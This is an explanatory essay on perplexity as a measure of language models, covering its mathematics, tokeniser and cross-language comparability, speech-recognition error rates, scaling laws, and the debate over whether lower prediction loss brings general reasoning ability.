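# Perplexity as a measure of language models, and whether optimising it departs from the abilities people want

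## What perplexity measures and when two scores can be compared

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Training lowers it, and researchers have used it for decades to judge whether models were getting better. Does lowering perplexity also give models the abilities people want when they use them?

A language model is a system that assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the text so far. A token is the unit of text the model predicts, usually a word or part of a word, and the program that cuts text into tokens is the tokeniser. To score a model, a researcher takes a passage, looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. This average is the loss, or cross-entropy. For a passage of N tokens x₁ to x_N it is

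L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and perplexity is its exponential:

PPL = exp(L)

The loss L is in nats per token with natural logarithms and in bits per token with base-2 logarithms. With base 2, perplexity is 2 to the power L, but its value is the same for both bases.

A tokeniser might split the twelve characters "the cat sat." into four tokens: three words, each with any space before it, and the full stop. If a model gives these tokens, in order, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they correspond to 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, for a total of 9 bits. This is 2.25 bits per token, so the perplexity is 2^2.25, or about 4.76.

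A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. One that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens would score V, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Perplexity is therefore often read as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model as uncertain as it was. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, advises treating this only as an intuition, since real uncertainty varies widely from one position to the next. In the example, the four probabilities average 1/4, yet the perplexity is above 4, because on a logarithmic scale a probability below the average raises perplexity more than one equally far above it lowers it. Changing only the full stop's probability, from 1/8 to 1/1024, would raise the total for the four tokens to 16 bits and the perplexity to 16. A best guess can also succeed far more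 often than one time in 250 when the perplexity is 250 per word, because always guessing "the" would be right for about 7% of the words in running English.

### The entropy floor

Some loss remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose that the next word after "She poured a cup of" is "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. A model that assigned exactly these probabilities would still have an average loss of 0.88 bits on that word.

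The general statement starts from the expected loss. Write p for the true distribution of the language and q for the model's. The cross-entropy, in the form that Jon May gives in his notes on language models, is

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The part that contains only p is the entropy of the text, or the entropy floor, which no change to the model can alter. Training can reduce only the remainder, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution.

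The divergence is never negative because ln t is at most t − 1 for any positive number t, with equality only at t = 1. If we set t = q(x)/p(x), multiply by p(x) and sum over every x that can occur, the left side becomes minus the divergence, in nats. The right side becomes the sum of the q(x) minus the sum of the p(x), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So the divergence is at least zero, and it equals zero only when q and p agree everywhere. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Statisticians call a scoring method with this property a proper scoring rule.

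Many natural-looking scoring rules lack this property. Suppose a researcher rewarded the model with the probability it gave to the word that came up. On the tea and coffee sentence, an honest 70/30 forecast would earn 0.58 on average, a 90/10 forecast 0.66, and certainty of tea 0.70, so the rule rewards overconfidence. Under the logarithmic loss, the honest forecast has an average loss of 0.88 bits and the 90/10 forecast 1.10 bits, while certainty of tea incurs an infinite loss the first time coffee comes up.

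Properness is useful in a training target because a model that minimises expected loss matches the true distribution of the text. But no model reaches that minimum, and properness describes only the minimum. Two imperfect models can have the same divergence from the true distribution and make quite different errors, and the proof gives no reason to think them equally useful. The proof also concerns expected loss over the language, whereas researchers can measure loss only on a sample. A model can lower its loss on the training sample by memorising it, so researchers measure on held-out text, which they keep out of training.

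### Measuring the floor for English

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried to estimate the entropy of English, the lowest average number of bits per letter that any predictor could achieve. He began with frequency tables. If all 26 letters are treated as equally likely, each takes 4.70 bits. Knowing how common each letter is reduces the average to 4.14 bits, knowing the previous letter reduces it to 3.56, and knowing the previous two reduces it to about 3.3. His tables stopped at three-letter sequences, so he turned to people to capture longer-range structure, reasoning that anyone who speaks a language implicitly knows an enormous amount about its statistics.

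Shannon's subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, trying each character until he got it right. In one run of 102 characters, his first guess was right 79 times, and he needed more than five guesses only eight times. Shannon realised that the list of guess counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1, ...) carries the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject, who made the same guesses in the same order, could turn the counts back into letters. The text's entropy per character is therefore no higher than that of the counts, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses. For an ideal guesser, it is also no lower than Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log i.

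With 100 preceding characters in view, these bounds came to 1.3 and 0.6 bits. This means a good reader predicting the next character of English is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely options, out of the 27 that the alphabet and the space allow. The figures are rough because Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error, and the lower bound strictly holds only if the guesser always tries letters from most to least likely. Shannon also used a single subject, so Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, using Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

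A model can take the place of the human guesser. Its expected loss equals the entropy of the language plus a term that is never negative, so the expected loss of any model is an upper bound on that entropy. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM (1992) used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and got a bound of 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, a balanced sample of printed English. They proposed the corpus as a standard for measuring progress in language modelling, and hoped that their bound would be the first in a series of falling bounds. The entropy itself is not known exactly, so we cannot tell from a loss alone how much of it a better model could remove.

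### Perplexity and speech recognition errors

The word "perplexity" comes from speech recognition. In Jelinek's formulation, a recogniser given acoustic data A searches for the word string W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W). The language model supplies P(W), the prior probability that somebody would say those words.

*Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks* (Jelinek, Mercer, Bahl and Baker, 1977) uses counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor branching factor, the number of words that can follow at a given point, adequately measures how hard a recognition task is. Two of the tasks it lists have vocabularies of 1,000 and 1,011 words, but perplexities per word of 21.11 and 6.41. Perplexity was first used in this way to describe tasks. Later researchers used it to evaluate models by holding the text fixed and varying the model.

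Researchers hoped that perplexity would predict speech-recognition errors. A speech-technology handbook hosted by Bielefeld University says that, as a first approximation, the lower the perplexity, the lower the error rate. The approximation is loose across tasks. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a page from the speech research group ISIP, lists broadcast news with a perplexity of 200 to 250 and a word error rate (roughly, the share of words the recogniser gets wrong) of 20%. Conversational speech has a lower perplexity, 100 to 150, but a higher error rate, 30%, because words that sound alike affect its error rate more than the number of plausible next words does.

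That comparison mixes recordings of very different kinds, so it leaves open whether perplexity ranks models correctly on a single task. Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, tested this on broadcast news. They built a mixture model, a weighted blend of smaller models for particular topics and styles, and cut its training data until its perplexity matched that of an ordinary trigram model, at 134.4. The trigram model had a word error rate of 37.9% and the mixture 39.3%. The probabilities that the two models assigned to the words that occurred had almost the same distribution, so the difference between the models had to lie in the probabilities of the words that did not occur.

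This makes sense because a recogniser has to pick the right word out of several that fit the sound, and it fails when the model rates a wrong candidate too highly. Perplexity depends only on the probability the model gives the right word, not on how it divides the rest among the other words. *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2006) makes the same point, that perplexity measures prediction on correct text while a recogniser must discriminate between alternatives.

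Across 50 varied models, Clarkson and Robinson found a correlation of 0.955 between perplexity and error rate. Perplexity separated good models from poor ones well enough, but it was less reliable for comparing models of similar quality, and even less so when researchers had tuned directly for it. Mixtures weighted to minimise perplexity had much lower perplexity than the trigram model but made no fewer errors, an early example of Goodhart's law. When Clarkson and Robinson chose the weights using a measure that also accounted for how probability was spread over other words, the error rate fell in all four of their comparisons, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

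The same pattern appears in current systems. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate*, Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) paired modern speech recognisers with language models of many sizes. On recordings of read English, halving the perplexity was associated with about 17% fewer errors when perplexity was below 50, but only about 6% fewer above that (both calculated from their fitted slopes). On spontaneous Spanish speech, the reduction was about 3% at most. One reason they give is that a modern recogniser learns its own language model from its training transcripts. In one of their systems, this internal model had a perplexity of 110, and adding an external model gave almost no benefit once the external model's perplexity exceeded roughly 100.

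In their cleanest test, they kept the same language model but sharpened or flattened its probabilities by a fixed formula, using a setting known as temperature. Perplexity on one test set ranged from 34.1 to 135.1, while the recogniser's error rate stayed between 3.71% and 3.87%. The recogniser multiplies the language model's log-probabilities by an adjustable weight, and retuning that weight largely undid the distortion. The change in perplexity reflected a real fault, since the distorted probabilities were badly calibrated, but that fault did not matter for choosing between candidate transcripts.

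### What has to match

Each of these experiments controlled the text and the tokens. Comparisons between published scores often do not, in which case a difference in perplexity may have nothing to do with the models.

The tokeniser causes the most trouble, because perplexity is an average per token. Return to "the cat sat." and suppose another model uses a tokeniser that cuts the same twelve bytes into six pieces. Suppose also that it predicts the passage exactly as well as before, at a total cost of 9 bits. The cost per token is now 1.5 bits and the perplexity 2^1.5, about 2.83. It has dropped from 4.76 with no improvement in prediction at all. The standard remedy is to divide by something the tokeniser cannot change:

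bits per byte = total loss in bits / length of the text in bytes

Both models cost 9/12 = 0.75 bits per byte. (A small wrinkle remains: a model can usually spell the same string with several different token sequences, and the usual calculation counts only one of them, so it slightly overstates the cost.)

Dividing by bytes does not correct for differences in context length. A model that sees more of the preceding text has more information to predict from, as Shannon's subject did. He guessed the next character correctly on the first try 60 times in 100 when he saw the preceding 14 characters, and 80 times in 100 when he saw the preceding 100. The upper bound on entropy fell from 2.1 to 1.3 bits between those two conditions, although the language and the kind of guesser were the same. A model's score therefore depends on the size of its context window and on whether the context resets at the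 end of each document or chunk.

Perplexity depends on the domain because some text is harder to predict. Shannon noted that newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry generally gave poorer scores than ordinary literary prose. A model with low perplexity on news may still have high perplexity on source code or medical text. When forecasters extrapolated scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, their forecasts directly covered only that collection.

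Preprocessing can affect perplexity more than any other choice. It includes whether the researcher lowercases the text, strips punctuation, or counts the end-of-sentence marker. Shannon's estimate from word frequencies was 2.62 bits per letter without spaces and 2.14 with them; the second is lower because the space is an extra symbol that is very easy to predict. More recently, Zeineldeen and colleagues scored an off-the-shelf model, Qwen2-0.5B, on transcripts of speech. Using a line break as the end-of-sentence marker cut its perplexity per word from 355.5 to 167.4, but the speech recogniser's error rate stayed at 4.42%.

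### Comparing across tokenisers and across languages

Taylor and McCoy, in a post on the Alignment Forum, propose a correction for the tokeniser that keeps the familiar scale. Their Weighted Perplexity Benchmark takes one tokeniser as the reference, in their case that of Meta's Llama 3. If the reference cuts a text into m tokens and another model's tokeniser cuts it into n, the normalised score is

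normalised PPL = PPL^(n/m)

which spreads the model's total loss over m tokens instead of n. They list results for 18 models on WikiText-2, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. The tokeniser of the Mixtral models produced 13.8% more tokens than the reference, and normalising raised the perplexity of one of them by 21.6%. That is enough to change the order of models, as four rows from Taylor and McCoy's results show:

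| Model | Tokens | Perplexity | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 288,768 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 328,704 | 2.97 | 3.46 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 328,704 | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 294,912 | 4.74 | 4.90 |

Mixtral 8x7B has a clearly better raw perplexity than Gemma 3 27B, but a slightly worse score after normalisation. The larger Mixtral and Llama 3.1 70B have nearly the same raw perplexity, but their normalised scores differ clearly.

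The method is simple and sound within its limits. It ranks models exactly as bits per byte would, because both divide the same total loss by a number fixed by the text, so its only advantage over that older measure is convenience. Taylor and McCoy concede that they used a single dataset and that anyone can game a public one over time. A model whose training data included those Wikipedia articles would score well because it had already seen them, and adjusting for token counts would not reveal this.

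Scores are harder to compare across languages. Researchers who want to know which languages a model handles well, or which are harder to model, often use parallel texts, in which each sentence has a translation in every language. They reason that if the meaning is the same, a difference in loss must come from the model or the language. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, object that the loss measures how predictable particular words are, and that the same meaning can be worded in many ways.

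One study tested whether parallel text makes comparisons between languages fair, using about 2,000 English news sentences. Each had four German versions by human translators, two of them paraphrased as heavily as possible. If the comparison were fair, the four German versions should all be easier to predict than the English sentence, or all harder. With separate small models for the two languages, some German versions were easier and others harder in 47% of cases. With a single model trained on many languages, this happened in 51% of cases. Measuring in bits per character instead of loss per token did not help.

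Averaging over many sentences made the comparison more consistent. Each of the four original German sets had a lower average loss than the English, 6.43 to 6.64 against 6.91. This changed only when Poelman and de Lhoneux re-sorted the translations so that one set held the most predictable version of every sentence and another the least predictable. The averages then ran from 5.89 to 7.23, and German came out easier or harder than English depending on the set. This is a worst case, since no ordinary test set would be that lopsided. But translators differ in style, so a modest gap between two languages could come from the translators alone. Poelman and de Lhoneux consider comparisons between models fair when the test set and the segmentation are the same, and potentially fair across segmentations if researchers rescale the scores to a shared unit such as characters.

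### Pretraining and post-training

The models' training histories also have to match. Developers train a modern language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text by minimising the loss defined above. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions or solve tasks, for instance on examples of good answers. The text it should now produce differs from the pretraining text, so its probabilities move towards a different target. Raschka notes that such a model can become more useful for chat without any improvement in perplexity on an unrelated pretraining corpus. Perplexity comparisons are therefore easiest to interpret between models that have only been pretrained.

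## The argument that better prediction brings general ability

Many researchers believe that a model trained to predict text well enough must also learn to reason and solve problems. Their argument has four steps:

1. People write text while reasoning about the world, so text carries traces of that reasoning.
2. A model soon learns spelling, grammar and common phrases. After that, it can predict better only by modelling the reasoning behind the text.
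3. Loss keeps falling predictably as developers add model size, data and computing power.
4. With enough training, a model will therefore acquire the abilities people used to write the text.

### Prediction as compression

The argument is older than large language models, and its early form concerns file compression. Arithmetic coding turns any language model into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each token, keeps a slice of the current interval whose width is proportional to that token's probability. In the earlier example, "the cat sat.", the four probabilities multiply to 1/512, so the last slice is 1/512 wide. Specifying a slice that narrow takes about 9 bits, the same as the total loss. A decoder with the same model can retrace the slices and recover the text, so a better model shortens the file by as many bits as it reduces the loss.

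The computer scientist Marcus Hutter founded the Hutter Prize on this equivalence. *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* asks entrants to compress a one-gigabyte extract of Wikipedia to less than 110 megabytes, or 0.88 bits per byte, on the grounds that "being able to compress well is closely related to intelligence". The decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants gain nothing by hiding the text inside it.

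The theoretical support for this argument is a result of Hutter's from 2000. Matt Mahoney, in his rationale for the prize, which Bowery (2006) posted as *Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence*, summarises it as a proof that finding a rational agent's optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. But no real computer can run Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every program that could have produced its observations and favours the shorter ones. The agent also has to search for good actions, which a compressor does not do. We can therefore learn something from the result about perfect compression, but very little about what a program gains by going from 0.89 to 0.88 bits per byte.

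### From spelling to reasoning

The essayist Gwern applied the idea to language models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 117 times as many as GPT-2. Although it was trained only to predict text, it could do simple arithmetic, translate and unscramble anagrams.

Gwern describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and matching the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to about 5. Learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together lowers it to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, the gains get smaller and require the model to learn increasingly difficult things.

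Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses one bit on the pronoun compared with a model that always gets it right. That is less than 0.02 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters, though every reader would notice the mistake. Keeping track of whether somebody is alive or dead over ten sentences saves even less, under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern concludes that the last bits a model learns to save are the deepest, because they require most of what people call intelligence.

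Gwern argues that models learn to reason because memorising works only when there is little data. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first memorising is easier. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and with enough examples the simplest way to predict them all is to learn to add.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the same case in interviews in 2023. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led somebody to write it. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, he gave the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit, and said that a model would have to follow the clues to predict the name.

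The example is persuasive, but a model can also predict that name fairly well without following the clues. It can rule out minor characters, or learn that the obvious suspect is seldom guilty. Each shortcut lowers the loss, and the argument doesn't show how far shortcuts can lower it before further improvement requires reasoning. Gwern had a similar worry. He calls the thesis "logically impeccable", but the argument alone didn't convince him, and he changed his mind only after GPT-3. Before then, he thought training might need more text than exists, or that models might keep learning facts without ever learning to reason.

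### Scaling laws

The claim that loss falls predictably has the most direct evidence. A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that when neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

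L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Every tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a cut of 16%. Data and compute had power laws of their own, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.05.

This formula has no entropy floor and sends the loss to zero as models grow, so Kaplan and colleagues said that the trend would have to level off eventually. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to more than 400 training runs:

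L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens and E is the floor. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from its limited data. With loss in nats per token, the fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Their best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that kind the formula gives

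L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

If a developer makes the model ten times larger without changing the data, the size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, about 2.19, from 0.083 to 0.038. The loss falls by 0.045 nats, or 2.3%, to 1.891, and perplexity falls from 6.93 to 6.63. Even an infinitely large model would lower the original loss by only 0.083 nats. Most of the remaining loss is the floor, and much of the rest comes from limited data.

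Researchers have since corrected both sets of results. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of 3.2. They showed this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher was four times larger but was trained on much less text, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

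They attributed part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the model as training proceeds. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and found other causes. The older paper left the model's last layer out of its compute count, used a warm-up period too long for small models, and did not tune the optimiser separately for each model size. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to the older paper's way of counting parameters, which matters most in small models.

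The constants for Chinchilla were also off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, recovered the data points from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them poorly. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives a floor of 1.82 nats, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The saving from a tenfold larger model is still about 0.045 nats, but the gap between Chinchilla's predicted loss and the floor shrinks from 0.25 nats to 0.16. Two fits to much the same experiments therefore differ by about a third in how much loss is left to remove.

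The floor also matters for a calculation in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern puts GPT-2's loss at 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and asks what another 30% reduction would bring if halving the loss brought so much. But the two figures are almost certainly in different units. The 3.3 is in bits, because it is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10. The 1.73 comes from OpenAI's scaling formula, which almost certainly gives nats, as the Kaplan paper does. In nats, GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the loss fell by about 25% from GPT-2 to GPT-3, not by half.

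This correction helps his case, because the 28% he projects from another thousandfold increase in compute would be at least as large as the step that impressed him. However, the projected loss, 1.24, comes from a curve without a floor and is well below both estimates of the floor for Chinchilla's data. The comparison is rough because the texts and tokenisers differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that the curve would hold that far.

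*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) maintains that scaling works, but only with very careful engineering, which helps explain why the field took so long to discover it. The supply of data is a harder limit. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever himself said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet.

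### The last sliver of loss

Scaling laws predict the loss, but the argument also needs a link from loss to ability. The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, grants nearly every other part of the argument. He accepts that developers can keep lowering the loss, perhaps down to the entropy of text, and that a model capturing every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. For instance, it would have to be able to write a textbook on an advanced branch of mathematics or play every part in a debate between leading economists.

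He questions how quickly better prediction would bring general ability. Most of the abilities people care about might appear only in the last small reduction before the lowest achievable loss, and that reduction might be too small for any ordinary test set to distinguish from noise. Reaching it might take ten times more compute, or 10^100 times more.

Sutskever's detective novel shows how small such a part of the loss could be. If there are ten equally likely suspects, a model that solves the crime saves log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on one token. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, this averages 0.000033 bits per token. If the difference between two models' losses on each token has a standard deviation of 1 bit, detecting an average gap that small at two standard errors would take about (2/0.000033)², or 3.6 billion, independent tokens.

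Anyone who thought to look for the ability could measure it easily by testing only the last pages of detective novels, where the gap is 3.3 bits and a few dozen books would be enough. But it would be hard to forecast, because the loss curve would barely move when the ability appeared. It would also be hard to train, because each book provides only one useful token.

Gwern and nostalgebraist therefore agree that the important gains are small on average, but they disagree about whether models were already making them. Gwern thought GPT-3 had shown that they were, because it gained new abilities from an affordable increase in scale. nostalgebraist replied that GPT-3, when shown up to 100 solved examples in the prompt, scored about the same on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts badly understated what GPT-3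 could do, or the extra size had added little. When he published the draft, he added that a method from March 2021 had since made GPT-type models perform as well as BERTs of similar size, so prompting had been part of the problem.

A commenter called janus gave the best reply in the discussion under nostalgebraist's post, pointing out that many tasks require a long run of steps with no fatal mistake. If a model gets each token acceptably right 90% of the time, it will complete a 100-token task with probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. At 99% per token the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A modest gain on each token can therefore turn a useless system into a reliable one, even if the last small improvement in prediction involves no new reasoning ability.

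nostalgebraist had not considered this, and accepted that it could explain some sudden improvements. He pointed out that it works only while the success rate per token is passing through the right range. Writing ordinary prose is also a long series of steps, and its quality had improved gradually, probably because even small models almost always chose an acceptable next word.

He also proposed a mechanism that would keep models from reaching the sliver. A program like gzip can compress a mathematics book without being able to do mathematics. He suspected that models similarly use the regularities they do understand to store enormous amounts of text they do not. So much text is left to memorise that loss could fall smoothly for a long time before a weakness in reasoning showed up in the curve. Gwern raised and dismissed this possibility, but the scaling laws cannot rule it out, because they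 describe how much the loss falls and not what the model learned to reduce it.

nostalgebraist also forecast that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. That has turned out wrong. Later models write long working programs and solve mathematical problems that were far beyond GPT-3, and in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* Gwern could already write, two years after GPT-3, that his hypothesis held up. But developers trained the later models further on exactly such tasks, so their success does not show that a lower pretraining loss would have been enough.

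### Models already predict better than people

Gwern compares models with people, whose performance he puts at about 0.7 bits per character, near the bottom of Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3. He asks how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicted every text as well as a person. His argument assumes that people are good at predicting text.

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people predict the next token. Sixty people went through passages of web text, guessing each token and then seeing the right answer. They averaged 29% correct across 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice made little difference. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, scored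 between 26% and 32%.

Some of the gap may have arisen because people had to guess fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues kept only whole words, the gap narrowed considerably, although this also removed many rare names that models know and people do not. An earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues on a podcast transcript found a smaller gap in the same direction, with accuracy of 28% for a group of 50 people and 36% for GPT-2.

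A single best guess does not give a perplexity, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Shlegeris and colleagues got round this with a second experiment, in which 54 people saw two candidates for the next token and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first was the real one. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x and y is the token that actually came next, then the probabilities sum to 1, and dividing by h(y) gives

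Σ h(x)/h(y) = 1/h(y)

Each answer gives one of the ratios on the left. To avoid asking for all 50,000 ratios, the experimenters drew the alternatives from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and weighted each ratio to correct for the alternative's chance of being drawn. They scored other language models the same way, including the rounding to eleven options.

People again did worse than GPT-2 small. This result is weaker than the first because it rests on 120 passages and some participants found the scoring confusing. The method also gives worse scores to people who are bad at expressing their uncertainty as numbers, even if they know the language well. An often-repeated claim that humans have a perplexity of 12, better than GPT-3's 20.5, has much weaker support. The figure of 12 was estimated from human ratings of how natural sentences sounded, by extending a curve well beyond the models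 used to fit it.

GPT-2 could not write a coherent page, so a model can pass human level at prediction long before it does at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probability well over all the plausible ones, and many features that help it do so don't affect whether a text makes sense.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) offers another explanation, that models simply store more general knowledge than people, and adds that a good predictor may still be poor at planning. Research on reading supports the point about knowledge. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists compare a model's probabilities with reading times. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that the match improved as models got better at prediction until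 around 2022, then got worse with every further improvement.

They attribute this to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. A model therefore predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", where many readers wouldn't know the answer. It also has access to every earlier word in its context. When a passage repeats, models give the repeated words a probability close to 1, which people don't do.

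This counts against the second step of the argument, at least as people usually put it. Much of the gain beyond human level seems to have come from better recall, so lower loss need not mean a better model of anyone's reasoning. Still, knowing more facts is useful, and a model can improve its memory and its reasoning at the same time. Supporters can also answer that prediction can improve far beyond human level. *quick thoughts on language models* argues that a perfect predictor would have to model the writer's thoughts, which is far beyond any person's ability, though it is unclear whether current methods will come close.

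### Predicting people's mistakes

If text reflects how people reason, it also reflects their mistakes. nostalgebraist observes that a large part of predicting text is working out which mistakes the current writer is likely to make and reproducing them. A model that answered every question correctly would predict internet forum posts poorly, because those posts often contain wrong answers.

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test, *TruthfulQA*, from 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a superstition or popular misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. However, they had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, which made poor results more likely for large models of that family.

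The trend with size did not last. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla a multiple-choice version of the test without worked examples, and it scored 43.6% where Gopher had scored 29.5%. Neither model had post-training, so here better prediction did bring more truthful answers. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, and that most of its improvement came with post-training.

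A good answer to the objection is that a model that can predict an expert in one passage and a muddled amateur in the next must somehow represent both, and the prompt determines which one appears. In the comments on nostalgebraist's post, janus reports asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers. It succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description of the task, 50% with ten worked examples, and 76% when janus set the task out as Python documentation with no examples. The model had the ability throughout, but the less suitable prompts failed to bring it out. On this view, pretraining supplies the abilities behind the text, but a user gets them only when the prompt makes a competent answer the likely continuation.

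Imitation does not explain every error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining would produce falsehoods even from text that contained none. For example, no pattern links names to birthdays, so a model that has not memorised an obscure person's birthday minimises its expected loss by spreading its probability over the 365 days of the year. If it then has to produce a date, it will almost always be wrong. For facts of this kind, the paper derives a rough lower bound on the error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of the birthdays wrong.

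A model could avoid such errors by saying that it does not know, but in pretraining it learns to say this only as often as the text makes it a likely continuation. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training often fails to correct this because most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

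## How a falling loss turns into test scores

As developers add compute, a model's loss usually falls smoothly, but its score on a test may stay near zero for a long time and then climb steeply. Part of the reason is that many tests accept only a fully correct answer, so small gains on each token multiply, as janus pointed out. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and the model gives each correct token the same probability. If the model writes by drawing tokens at random according to its probabilities, it succeeds this often:

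| Probability of each correct token | Loss on these tokens (nats) | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

From the first row to the last, the loss falls by less than 0.1 nats, while the success rate rises almost sevenfold.

The tokens don't have to be equally likely. It follows from the definition of loss that, for any answer of n tokens with an average loss of L,

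success rate = exp(−nL)

If an answer is 20 tokens long and the loss is 1 nat per token, the model gets the whole answer right about twice in a billion attempts. At 0.5 nats it succeeds once in 22,000, and at 0.25 nats 0.7% of the time. The loss has then fallen by three quarters, but the model would still have about an even chance of getting no questions right on a 100-question test. Nearly all of the visible improvement comes as the loss falls from 0.25 nats to zero.

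Many testers have the model choose its most probable token each time instead of drawing at random, which can make the jump in scores sharper. If the correct token has a probability of 0.49 and a rival has 0.51, the model always chooses the wrong one. Raising the correct token to 0.51 and lowering the rival to 0.49 makes the model always choose correctly, but reduces the loss on that token by only 0.04 nats.

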